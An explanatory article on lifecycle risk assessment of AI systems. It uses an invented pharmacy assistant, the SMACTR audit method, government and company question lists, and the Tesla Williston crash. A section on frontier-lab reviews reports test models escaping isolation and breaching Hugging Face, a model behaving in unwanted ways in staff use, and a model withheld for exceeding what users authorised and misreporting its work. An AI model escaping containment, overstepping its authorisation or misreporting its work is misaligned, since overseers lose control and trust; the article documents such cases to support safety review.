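# Lifecycle risk assessment for deployed AI systems: users, bad actors, unplanned conditions and design decisions

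## What is a lifecycle risk assessment of an AI system?

A lifecycle risk assessment of an AI system is a systematic search for the ways the system could do harm, at every stage from first proposal to permanent shutdown. The assessors identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and report the results to people who can change or stop the system. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) recounts that engineers assessed nuclear power plants, civil aviation and the transport of hazardous materials this way long before anyone did so for AI. The practice is newer in AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists safety audits of whole systems, and of the organisations behind them, as uncommon.

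### An invented example: the pharmacy assistant

A fictional chain of high-street pharmacies offers its customers a chat assistant. Customers log in through the chain's app and ask questions such as whether to take a tablet with food, what to do after a missed dose, or whether a cough syrup clashes with something they already take. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, writes the answers. The chain rents this model from a supplier. The chain's software team built the rest, including the chat window, the standing instructions sent to the model with every question, and the links to customers' medication records and to the ordering system. The chain runs the service and is responsible for it.

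Without a pharmacist, the assistant can answer general questions about medicines and reorder a doctor's existing prescription at the same dose if it has repeats left. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or reorder a controlled drug (one the law restricts because people abuse it or come to depend on it). Those requests go to the pharmacist on duty. A pharmacist also checks every packed order against the prescription before it leaves the shop, but does not see the conversation that led to the order.

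Real services come close to this. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't write new prescriptions, renew controlled substances or change treatment. Its chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and looks the prescription up in a national database, then either renews it or hands the patient to a doctor, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In July 2026 human doctors still reviewed every order, though the company expected to end that review soon. Another Utah pilot has since gone further, with an app that writes new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Physicians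 check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and will eventually check only a monthly sample of at least 10%.

### System, hazard, harm and risk

The rented language model is only one part of the pharmacy's system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines a model as an architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers set during training), and a system as a model plus other components, such as an interface for inputs and outputs. A risk assessment also has to include the people who operate the system and the procedures they follow, since a staff rota can determine whether anybody reads a warning in time.

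The terms used to describe harm come mostly from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. AI can also damage people's rights, for instance by refusing a service to one group, so assessors of AI systems usually count that too. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. If the assistant's copy of the medication records is a week old, that is a hazard, even on a day when it harms nobody.

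The risk from a hazard depends on the probability of harm and its severity. ISO/IEC divide the probability into how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage. A wrong answer about a vitamin carries little risk if a pharmacist reads it within the hour, but the same mistake about a blood thinner carries a great deal if a customer who lives alone gets it at midnight. In this vocabulary, "safe" means free of intolerable risk, not free of all risk, and what counts as tolerable depends on the values of the society concerned.

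People often use "risk assessment" to mean a model evaluation or an audit, which are related but different activities. A model evaluation measures a model's performance on a set of tasks, for example the share of questions on a pharmacists' exam that it answers correctly. A risk assessment uses such scores as one input. An audit examines a system and its development against a stated standard and documents the evidence. Auditors might check whether the pharmacy chain assessed its risks and acted on what it found. If the records have gaps, the auditors may have to do part of the assessment themselves.

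Risk management is broader than risk assessment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes it as a continuous process that covers all of an organisation's potential risks and includes the assessment of particular systems. The difference matters because an organisation's risks are not the same as its customers'. Tan and colleagues examined an established list of sixty-four software risks and found that almost all were threats to the project's success and only two were risks to users.

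### Where risk enters

Agencies divide the lifecycle in different ways. The Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* runs from design through data, training, evaluation, integration, deployment and monitoring to decommissioning. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, uses seven phases that start with planning and end with the evaluation of real-world performance, with no separate phase for retirement. Whichever scheme assessors use, they need to be able to trace a hazard to the point where someone could have prevented it.

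Some risk comes from the task itself, so it is present when a system is proposed, before anyone has written code. Tan and colleagues compare a slightly inaccurate program that gives feedback on ungraded homework with the same program marking national exams. The pharmacy chain's decisive proposal was to have the assistant place orders as well as answer questions.

Designers then turn the aim into something a computer can calculate, usually using a stand-in for what people want. An automated essay grader for the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, favoured long words and long essays over relevant content and marked memorised text too highly. An assistant tuned to please customers could go wrong in a similar way, because a reassuring answer may earn a better rating than a correct one.

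The data also bring risks. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses a hypothetical example to show why "biased data" is too broad a diagnosis. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and reduces the problem by adding many more pictures of women. A colleague whose hiring program underrates women also adds more data on women, but nothing changes. The smile detector had too few examples of women, while the hiring program had learned from human ratings of candidates, which the colleague had treated as measures of ability. More ratings from the same source repeated the fault. Data can also leave people out. For example, data gathered through smartphone apps will include too few older people, which is a concern for a pharmacy that serves them.

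One risk in training is that a single model may have to serve groups that differ in important ways. Suresh and Guttag give the example of medicine, where men and women with similar underlying conditions can have different symptoms and a different course of illness. Testing adds another risk when the test cases do not resemble the eventual users, or when the chosen score has little to do with how the system will be used. Programming errors may also go unnoticed. Tan and colleagues point out that deep learning systems, which include language models, often keep running despite mistakes in their code instead of crashing.

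Once the system is released, some people use it in ways its makers did not intend. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms, highlights the drift from a system that assists a person to one that acts alone. During operation, customers and medicines change, and so does the rented model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that a supplier may update a model outside the system owner's control, in which case the version in use is no longer the one that passed the tests. At retirement, when the pharmacy chain switches the assistant off, some customers will have come to rely on it for repeat prescriptions, and years of conversations about their health will remain on a server.

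People often notice a risk at a later stage of an AI system's lifecycle than the one where it entered. MIT researchers used a language model to sort a large collection of AI governance documents by lifecycle stage, and found that the documents mention risks most often at deployment and operation rather than at data collection. Harm becomes visible at deployment and operation, but fixing it may require changes several stages earlier, and if a company rents its model, someone else may have to make them.

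### Why testing the model is not enough

Suppose the language model answers 99% of a set of medicine questions correctly. That score is useful because a more accurate model will mislead fewer customers, but it is little help in predicting what happens after a wrong answer. The textbook chapter *Safety* distinguishes reliability, which is how consistently a part performs as specified, from safety, which is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. Accidents can happen even when every part works as specified, because the parts interact in a way nobody foresaw or because the designers assumed something false about the world.

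In an example the chapter takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas in time makes the tank safer even if the walls stay thin. Similarly, a pharmacy can build a fairly safe service on a fallible model, as long as something else catches the dangerous mistakes.

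Khlaaf also criticises AI researchers for often treating a system as safe if it does what its designers intended. Meeting that intent is a requirement like any other, and the intent itself can lead to harm. For example, a self-driving car must move into the correct lane before a turn. It could pass every test of that requirement and still fail a separate safety requirement, which is that crossing the lane boundary must not force other road users travelling at legal speeds to brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit.

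In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, first written for a 2020 workshop, Raji and Dobbe (2024) reached a similar view by examining actual failures. A well-known 2016 list of problems by Amodei and colleagues had defined accidents as departures from what a designer had in mind. Raji and Dobbe compared three of those problems with real cases, including fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars and IBM Watson's advice on cancer treatment, and identified three themes.

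Raji and Dobbe argue that errors of engineering practice deserve as much attention as flaws in theory. Engineering practice here means ordinary work such as specifying the task, integrating the parts and maintaining them, which safety research tends to skip. They also argue that safety researchers must learn from real cases, because it is easy to misjudge how engineers make decisions and how people affect the outcome when speculating about an accident. Finally, they argue that safety work must consider stakeholders beyond the designer. Their example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Subscribers sued over the exposure of their private viewing records, a harm unrelated to whether the recommendations got better.

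A handful of chosen cases cannot show how common such failures are, and Raji and Dobbe offer the themes for discussion rather than as a measured result. The cases do show that a review of only the model would have missed much of what went wrong.

### Four questions

An assessor can organise the search around four questions, and the pharmacy assistant shows why no single one will do.

A lifecycle risk assessment identifies both who uses the system and whom it affects, since these can be different people. For example, a woman who looks after her father logs in with her own account and asks whether his new painkiller is safe with his other medicines. Her father has never used the app. The assistant compares the painkiller with the medicines on her record and finds no clash, so it misses the blood thinner he takes.

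A lifecycle risk assessment covers people who might abuse the system. For example, a man with a stolen password could reorder a stranger's weight-loss injections, collect them and sell them, and the stranger would lose their next repeat prescription.

Both people use the assistant in a way the chain did not intend, but the daughter's use is foreseeable misuse and the thief's is malicious misuse. ISO/IEC define reasonably foreseeable misuse as unintended use that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", including that of children, older people and people with disabilities. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has a similar definition that also covers interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Neither definition mentions motive, so a predictable theft might also fit. It is still better for an assessor to treat the two kinds of misuse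 separately, because they call for different safeguards. If the assistant asked "Is this medicine for you?", the daughter would probably say no and get better advice, but the thief would say yes.

Findings about deliberate attacks and ordinary use can differ for the same system. An outside team that deliberately attacked Doctronic's tool found potential vulnerabilities, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

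A lifecycle risk assessment also covers conditions nobody planned for. During a shortage, the wholesaler sends tablets of twice the usual strength, and the pharmacists print labels that tell customers to take one instead of two. The assistant still tells them to take two because it draws on the original prescription. This happens without any misuse or broken part. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported a broadly similar worry, that Doctronic could miss warning signs a human doctor would catch, and a separate one, that patients with an addiction might manipulate it.

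The assessor also asks which design decisions create or reduce the danger. Some decision lies behind each of the hazards above, but asking about decisions separately leads the assessor to examine choices that seemed sensible and that no unusual user or event would reveal. For example, a customer mentions in the chat that she is pregnant, and a minute later reorders her usual blood-pressure tablets, which can harm an unborn child. The pharmacist receives only the name of the drug and the dose, because the software team wanted to keep conversations private. A short note attached to the order would give the pharmacist a chance to stop it, but would reduce the customer's privacy.

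## What are the steps of an end-to-end audit?

Besides the four questions, an assessor needs an order of work and a way for the findings to influence the company's decision on whether to launch. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a five-stage audit called SMACTR, which stands for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The artifacts are documents. Most of the nine researchers worked at Google. They describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they think the slowness is useful when the stakes are high.

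SMACTR is an internal audit, in which employees examine their own company's product before launch. They can see the training data and earlier versions of a model, which companies tend to guard as trade secrets. Outside auditors can often only send inputs to the finished system and study the outputs. The drawback is that internal auditors have the same employer as the people they audit. They check the product against the company's own declared principles, such as privacy or fairness, because AI had few formal standards in 2020. The audit can't be much better than those principles, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find many companies' principles vague.

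Two invented clients of an invented consultancy illustrate the stages. Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc. runs photo booths and wants a smile detector that triggers the camera. The other client wants a tool that screens for child abuse, similar to real tools that researchers and journalists had already studied.

### Scoping: what is the product for, and whom could it hurt?

The auditors begin by establishing why anyone wants the product and which of the company's principles apply to it. They look for similar systems elsewhere in the company or at competitors, but do little work on the product itself at this stage. The product team supplies its requirements document and a written statement of the principles it accepts.

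The auditors then write an ethical review, which covers who the system is likely to affect and how. They also write a social impact assessment, which describes how the system might change people's health, rights, property or communities, and how much the setting could worsen a given harm. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because engineers have trouble seeing their own assumptions. They also suggest asking reviewers whether they might later regret their first judgement.

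The harms that the two clients' systems could cause already look very different at this point. The photo booth is likely to do no worse than annoy or exclude a customer, while a poor screening tool could contribute to a child's death or split up a family.

For the pharmacy assistant, the auditors would study Doctronic's service in Utah as a comparable system. They would also want a pharmacist on the review board and probably someone who manages a relative's medicines.

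### Mapping: who built what, and what do they believe about it?

At this stage, still before any testing, the auditors map the people inside the company who are involved in the product, interview them, and review existing design records. They also get an overview of the engineering, which is especially useful when several models feed into one product. They use this information to start a list of ways the product could fail, using FMEA, a method engineers developed for other industries, and decide which failures to test for first.

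Raji and colleagues defend interviews, which a busy company may want to skip because they are slow. They use an argument from Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose gas tank example appeared earlier. In a large organisation, decisions that are each right in their own context can combine to cause an accident. At the pharmacy chain, a software engineer might defend keeping the conversations private, while a pharmacist might mention assuming that the assistant would pass on anything important, such as a pregnancy. Both are being reasonable, but together their views could leave the pharmacist unaware of a pregnancy, and this hazard may not appear in anything either of them has written down.

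Auditors should also ask people why they chose the metrics they use to judge the system. For the child-abuse tool, a false alarm adds to the workload of overstretched staff and may separate a family that could have recovered, while a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. Weighing these errors against each other requires a value judgment, which somebody in the company has usually made without saying so. The smile detector has a milder version of the problem, since it will more often fail autistic people whose expressions differ from the usual ones and people from cultures where one doesn't smile for a formal photograph.

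### Artifact collection: do the documents exist, and are they right?

The auditors write a checklist of the documents that the team should have produced during development, and the product and engineering teams supply them. Model cards and datasheets are particularly important. A model card describes how a team built a model, what it is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how its makers collected it and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of doing so. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or require the team to write it.

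The smile detector uses CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face images. Raji and colleagues report that it is fairly balanced by gender (58.1% female and 42% male) but not by age, since 77.8% of the faces are of people aged 45 or younger. They also report that 14.2% of the faces are lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned, but these two figures are reversed. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) lists 85.8% as lighter and 14.2% as darker.

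The mistake is easy to make, but engineers who acted on it would add lighter-skinned faces to a dataset that already has far too many of them. An auditor who only checked that a datasheet was supplied would miss the mistake, so someone has to compare the datasheet with its source. Even the correct figures are rough. Merler and colleagues warn that "darker" and "lighter" do not mean the same thing across the datasets they compare.

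A company that rents its model has a further problem because much of the paperwork belongs to the supplier. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) point out that buyers often have only the supplier's documentation and public test results to go on. The researchers recommend that the people who know each part best assess its risks while they still remember the details. At the pharmacy chain, the software team would assess the standing instructions it wrote for the model, and the pharmacists would assess the circumstances in which customers use the service.

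Piorkowski and colleagues add that a company with a new use for a model can reuse some of its earlier findings about the model, but must assess the new use afresh. If the pharmacy chain later gives the same model to its marketing department, for example, it can keep some of those findings, provided that the supplier hasn't changed the model since.

### Testing: can the auditors make it fail?

Most of the hands-on work happens in this step, and the auditors do it. In adversarial testing, they act like hostile users or give the system unusual inputs to try to produce the failures on their list. For the photo booth, they might use pictures designed to confuse the detector. For the screening tool, they would invent family profiles and vary details that correlate with race or social class, to check whether the tool treats those groups differently.

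In the invented story, the booth works less well for some under-represented groups. Both products also raise privacy concerns, because one handles images of faces and the other handles records about children. The auditors enter each problem in a risk chart and mark it high, medium or low according to its likelihood and severity. They take severity from the earlier interviews and impact assessment, and likelihood from how often the failure occurred in adversarial tests.

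That last step is questionable because a tester who is trying to break a system will meet some failures much more often than ordinary customers do, and may never meet others, such as the one triggered by the daughter's innocent question about her father's painkiller. The tests show that a failure is possible and roughly how hard it is to provoke, but estimating how often it will happen in a real pharmacy requires other evidence.

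### Reflection: should the product go ahead?

The auditors compare the test results with the principles from the scoping stage and agree with the engineers on a plan for fixing what they can. They gather the records of the whole process into a design history file and use it to write a summary report for the company's leaders.

Raji and colleagues think the photo booth could go ahead after some changes. The engineers might retrain the detector with more pictures of under-represented people. The company could treat a smile as a good pose for a photo without inferring that the customer is happy. The company could also leave the automatic trigger off until a customer agrees to it on the screen, and explain how it stores pictures of faces.

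The screening tool might stall or be cancelled, because its failures are far more serious and it is much less clear that the team could fix them. If the designers make the tool more sensitive, it will usually miss fewer abused children but wrongly flag more families. More data might improve both rates, but it can't settle how many wrongly separated families would be acceptable for each child rescued. Raji and colleagues would want a further inquiry into whether anyone should build such a tool and whether this team can make it safe.

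The contrast is persuasive, but the researchers completed a worked example, with filled-in templates, only for the photo booth and just sketched the harder case. They also set no passing standard. They ask how similar a system's performance across groups must be to be acceptable, and hope that somebody will develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Until then, two careful audit teams could follow all five stages and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

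### Question lists

A full SMACTR audit is difficult for a small team. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) cites earlier research in which developers often struggled even to start an impact assessment and needed more guidance. Governments and companies have responded with lists of questions.

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September, is for public-sector teams that design, buy or run AI systems. The team should include lawyers, security staff, experts in the service and some of its users, ideally under a named AI governance officer. They work through questions in nine categories:

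- financial risks
- legal and regulatory compliance
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning whether people can challenge a result and have a wrong put right
- technical robustness
- security
- risks to people and the environment

The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and enters it in a workbook with an owner and a planned response. Anyone who divides the work by category should check the headings first, because the published page puts the opening questions of most categories under the previous category's heading. For example, the question about attackers belongs to security but appears under technical robustness.

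Microsoft (2022) requires its teams to complete an impact assessment and get it approved before development starts. They must review it at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new stage of release. The form centers on intended uses, which Microsoft defines as descriptions of who will use the system, for what purpose and where. In the pharmacy example, "a customer at home reorders a repeat prescription" is an intended use, while the chat window is a feature.

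The team answers the same eight questions for every intended use. According to Microsoft's guide to the form, these cover who has a stake in the system, how each might benefit or be harmed, fairness, the maturity of the technology, the complexity of the task and the setting, and the role of humans. In a later section on adverse impact, the team checks whether Microsoft restricts this kind of use or counts it as sensitive. Microsoft requires teams to report sensitive uses to a central office.

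Other organisations have used the form too. Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, completed it for a public chatbot pilot, and the completed document is available under the title *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2*. The agency listed fluent spoken Māori only as a possible future feature, so a reader can see that Māori speakers would get less from the pilot.

ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard for this work, gives guidance on when in the lifecycle to assess an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society, and on how to document the results. It covers foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, including the daughter's questions on her father's behalf.

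### Where the lists are thin

Both lists cover users and the people around them well. The UK government asks whom the system's output affects and how, and raises this again under transparency, fairness and redress. It also asks how the team will protect vulnerable users. Microsoft has its teams consider stakeholders separately for each intended use, so a team that described the pharmacy's two functions properly would consider the father once for each.

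Deliberate abuse gets less attention than the number of security questions suggests. The UK government asks "Who are the new threat actors?" only as part of a question about new ways the organisation itself could be attacked. Most of the other security questions concern tampered data, vulnerable models and staff training. An audit using these questions could miss the man who reorders a stranger's weight-loss injections, because he does the pharmacy chain little damage and every part of the system works normally for him.

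The toolkit also defines a risk as an event that affects "your objectives", the same bias Tan and colleagues found in older lists of software risks. In Microsoft's form, the thief comes up only in the part on adverse impact, not in the questions on intended uses. A separate template for software projects, Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, adds a security analysis. It opens with a warning that the assessment can't certify that a system is completely safe or fair.

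Unplanned conditions are the weakest area. The UK government asks whether the system works as intended in "less than ideal conditions" and with unexpected data, and repeats a similar question under security and safety. A team would probably struggle to answer this for situations it hasn't thought of. The toolkit's advice elsewhere to stress-test the system and study past incidents is more useful. Microsoft's question about the complexity of the setting might lead a team to think about the wholesaler, but probably not about double-strength tablets.

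Most of the UK questions on design are about the choice of model, such as why the team picked it over others, and few are about the product around it, such as whether an assistant that answers questions should also place orders. One excellent exception is that if the system depends on a human check, the team must consider whether the person has the expertise and information to do it well. The pharmacy chain's team would have to answer that the pharmacist has the expertise but can't see that the customer is pregnant.

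### From "have you considered?" to "show me"

Many of the UK questions ask whether the team has considered something. A team can truthfully answer yes after a five-minute conversation, or after deciding to do nothing. A reviewer who sees only the "yes" can't distinguish either from a month of testing. The people who fill in the form usually want the project to go ahead, and once they have answered yes, nobody has much reason to raise the subject again. Raji and colleagues therefore advise against yes/no questions in design checklists and prefer to have engineers describe how they assess a risk.

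A description is better, but a fluent writer can describe a process that nobody follows, so it's safer to ask for evidence. One of the UK questions begins "Has GDPR's right to rectification been considered". (The GDPR is the data protection law that, among other things, entitles people to have wrong information about them corrected.) For the pharmacy assistant, an auditor could replace it with this:

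To test whether an assistant uses corrected records, auditors enter a false penicillin allergy in three test accounts, then report the error as a customer would. They document when each report arrived, who corrected the record and when, and what the assistant next answered about penicillin. If any answer still relied on the old record, the launch is postponed.

The team can fail this version. It might also learn, for instance, that staff correct the main record within an hour while the assistant keeps using last week's copy.

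Questions like this take far longer to answer, and nobody could finish if all of the toolkit's questions were written this way. Yes/no questions are still useful for checking that something exists, such as an incident response plan. The UK government also includes many open questions, such as how the team has tested for bias. It would make sense to demand evidence only for the hazards that could seriously hurt somebody.

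### Keeping the findings up to date

An audit report describes a system as it was when the auditors finished. Raji and colleagues recognised that AI developers work in quick cycles, which is awkward for a method that relies so much on documents. System cards, which resemble model cards but cover the whole system, are a partial remedy. Several large AI companies publish them.

In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at the software company Red Hat complain that the published cards don't mention which safety problems the developers have already fixed. They propose a card with a hazard log, which lists the possible harms that staff have found through deliberate attacks, security analysis and ethical review. For each hazard, the card gives the probability that a certain input will cause it, and the safeguards against it. The card leaves out severity because that depends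 on where and how somebody uses the system, so a pharmacy chain that received such a card would have to assess severity itself.

In their example, monitoring of a health chatbot shows a jump in complaints, and staff discover that users can get plausible but dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The safety team gives the hazard a number, ASH-2025-0142 (ASH stands for AI safety hazard). Engineers make a separate safety filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions and instruct the chatbot to refer people to a professional when such trends come up. They then publish a new version of the card, with the hazard in the log and a note of what changed.

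An auditor could follow this trail from complaint to repair, which is a real improvement on a report that is simply filed away. But the published entry contains no test result showing that the trick no longer works, and the incident report it links to is internal. Until a central body exists, each company would also number its own hazards, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit could cause confusion and overlapping numbers.

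Because the card is machine-readable, a company could set its software to block any release in which a known hazard has no safeguard listed. This would stop people from forgetting a known hazard altogether. The software can't determine whether the safeguard is any good, so a careless team could pass this check as easily as a paper checklist.

### Reviews between training, staff use and release

The companies that build the most capable models have a reason to hold reviews well before public release, because these models can do harm before any customer has access to them. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

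The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already covered some of this. If a model reached a "High" level of dangerous capability, the company had to sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, it also needed safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. An internal advisory group recommended safeguards, the company's leaders approved or rejected them, and a committee of the board oversaw the decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing those thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

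OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access because it can't yet be confident of how they will behave. When employees start using a model for practical work, they may connect it to the internet, Slack and the company's code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the document. From then on, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour, along with live monitoring and limits built into the surrounding system.

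Staff use also works as a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model designed to work on a task for a long time. The model had passed earlier tests, but in staff use it behaved in unwanted ways that those tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

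These reviews can also stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for how it reported its work to them. For an auditor, a refusal like this is better evidence that the reviews work than any description of the process, since a review that never stops a release may be a formality.

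It is harder to establish what the bar consists of. OpenAI writes that its advisory group "may" review the decisions, so an auditor would want to know which ones it did review. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act, and the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI is modest about its safety cases, the structured arguments it now uses to justify moving forward. In September it called them "an aspirational north star", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

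In *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a critic on the Alignment Forum searched the literature for the conditions under which a developer may resume after a pause. Apart from standards for protecting a model from theft, the critic found little more than the phrase "reduced to an acceptable level". The critic relied on an AI model's help for the search and may have missed something. If the critic is right that little else exists, a company could pause for good reasons and restart simply because enough time had passed.

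The pharmacy chain could copy the three stages on a small scale, first using test accounts for invented patients, then its own staff, and then customers of a few branches. It could also write down in advance the conditions for restarting a suspended service. For example, if a wrong dose forces the chain to suspend reordering, the service might stay off until the team has found the cause, repeated the failed order successfully in a test account and got a signature from a pharmacist who didn't work on the assistant.

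## Who uses the system, and who else does it affect?

Even a launch in a few branches would put the pharmacy assistant in front of people the chain has never thought about. To find them in advance, an assessor can list six groups:

- intended users, for whom the company designed the system
- actual users, who include anyone else who gets hold of it
- operators, the staff who run the system, check its output or deal with its failures
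- people the system makes decisions about
- people whose data it uses, in training or in daily operation
- bystanders, who have no dealings with the system but can suffer if it goes wrong

For each group, the assessor asks what its members want, what they know, what they believe about the system and what they stand to lose. Their wants and beliefs help predict how they will behave. They often know something that the system needs and doesn't have.

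With recruitment software, for example, applicants have the most to lose but never use the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes a system that reads CVs, scores applicants against a job description and gives recruiters, its intended users, a shortlist. An applicant may well believe that a person read the CV, and can explain things the software has no data on, such as the reason for a two-year gap in employment. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's software developers and compliance staff to write their questions for checking such a system. An assessor should also talk to applicants, including rejected ones, since a company seldom hears from them.

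The product plan will name the intended users, but to find the actual ones, it's better to ask the staff who answer the phones or work at the counter. One person can belong to several groups and should appear in each, because the answers may differ from group to group. The assessor should mark which answers rest on evidence and which are guesses.

### Roles that are easy to overlook

Khlaaf lists eight roles: end users, model users, model subjects, data subjects, data owners, model owners, data labellers and "humans in the loop". Khlaaf doesn't define most of them, but they are easy to apply to the pharmacy assistant. A customer is an end user. The chain is a model user because it builds its service on a model that the supplier owns. A customer whose repeat order the assistant accepts or refuses is a model subject, and everyone in the medication records is a data subject.

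Data labellers sort and annotate examples for training, and a company can easily forget them because they finish before customers start using the system. In one of Khlaaf's sample hazards, labellers have to read material that promotes hate crimes against people of their own gender identity, which could cause lasting mental illness. Raji and Dobbe add that labellers are often poorly paid and poorly trained. The pharmacy chain can't change a supplier's working conditions by itself, but it can ask about them before signing a contract.

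A human in the loop is a person whom the designers place somewhere in an automated process. Khlaaf objects that companies use such people to shift accountability and to avoid further safety measures, often without specifying what the person is supposed to do. Khlaaf's list includes nine possible jobs, taken from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. In rough terms, they are:

- corrective: fix the system's mistakes, including by helping to retrain the model
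- resilience: take over or stop the system when it fails
- justificatory: give reasons for a decision, so that people can accept it
- dignitary: make sure that the people affected deal with a human being
- accountability: carry the responsibility if something goes wrong
- stand-in: represent human values, or show that somebody is doing something
- friction: slow the process down
- warm body: keep a human in employment
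- interface: help users deal with the system

The pharmacist who checks every packed order does some of these jobs much better than others. The pharmacist can correct a wrong box of tablets, but not wrong advice given in a conversation that the chain keeps private. The check adds useful friction, but it provides resilience only if the pharmacist can switch the assistant off. Because the pharmacist signs for the order, the pharmacist is also accountable for it, perhaps even for a mistake that was impossible to catch.

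The human in the loop needs time as well as information. A pharmacist who checks 300 orders in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, if there are no interruptions. Even when a check is possible, people may rarely carry it out. Raji and Dobbe note that Uber's managers could review how its test drivers behaved, but rarely did so before one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. An assessor should therefore ask for the record of the last few times the human in the loop stopped something.

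### Two pictures of the same system

The pharmacy's software team knows that the assistant checks a new medicine only against those on the account holder's record. A customer sees the chain's logo, logs in with her usual password and gets fluent answers that mention her tablets by name. She could reasonably conclude that the assistant checks against everything she takes, including the herbal sleeping pills she bought at a supermarket.

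This mistaken picture can lead to overreliance, which means trusting a system further than its performance justifies. The customer doesn't mention the sleeping pills because she thinks the assistant has already taken them into account. It can also lead to use outside the intended purpose. A customer who thinks the assistant can answer questions about medicines in general may ask it about her father's painkiller, or whether the painkiller is safe for her dog.

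An assessor can check with little effort whether users understand the system well enough to use it safely. The designers list the five or six facts that users must know, and the assessor asks a couple of dozen users whether each is true. If half of them wrongly think a pharmacist reads the chat, the team has found a hazard before it has hurt anyone.

### The Tesla crash near Williston

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, a set of features that control a car's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and its position in the lane. The truck turned left across the highway in front of him, and the car hit the trailer at 74 mph without braking. The weather was clear, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, calculated that the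 two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react (*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017).

Tesla had not designed the car's automated systems to recognise a truck crossing its path, and other manufacturers' systems at the time couldn't reliably do so either. The driver had to notice the truck himself. In the manual, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and said that the steering feature was for highways with entry and exit ramps. These instructions were in a ten-page section with 16 separate warnings. Local roads joined the highway near Williston directly, but the driver could still use Autopilot there.

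The car monitored the driver by sensing whether his hands were on the steering wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During those 37 minutes, the car detected his hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and sounded a chime six times. It never sounded the second, louder chime, which suggests that he touched the wheel just long enough to stop the warnings.

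The NTSB concluded that a hand on the wheel is a poor measure of attention because driving is mainly a visual task. It also found that the car's driver didn't understand Autopilot's limits and relied on it too much, which made him inattentive. It attributed the crash to this inattention combined with the truck driver's failure to give way. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let the car's driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

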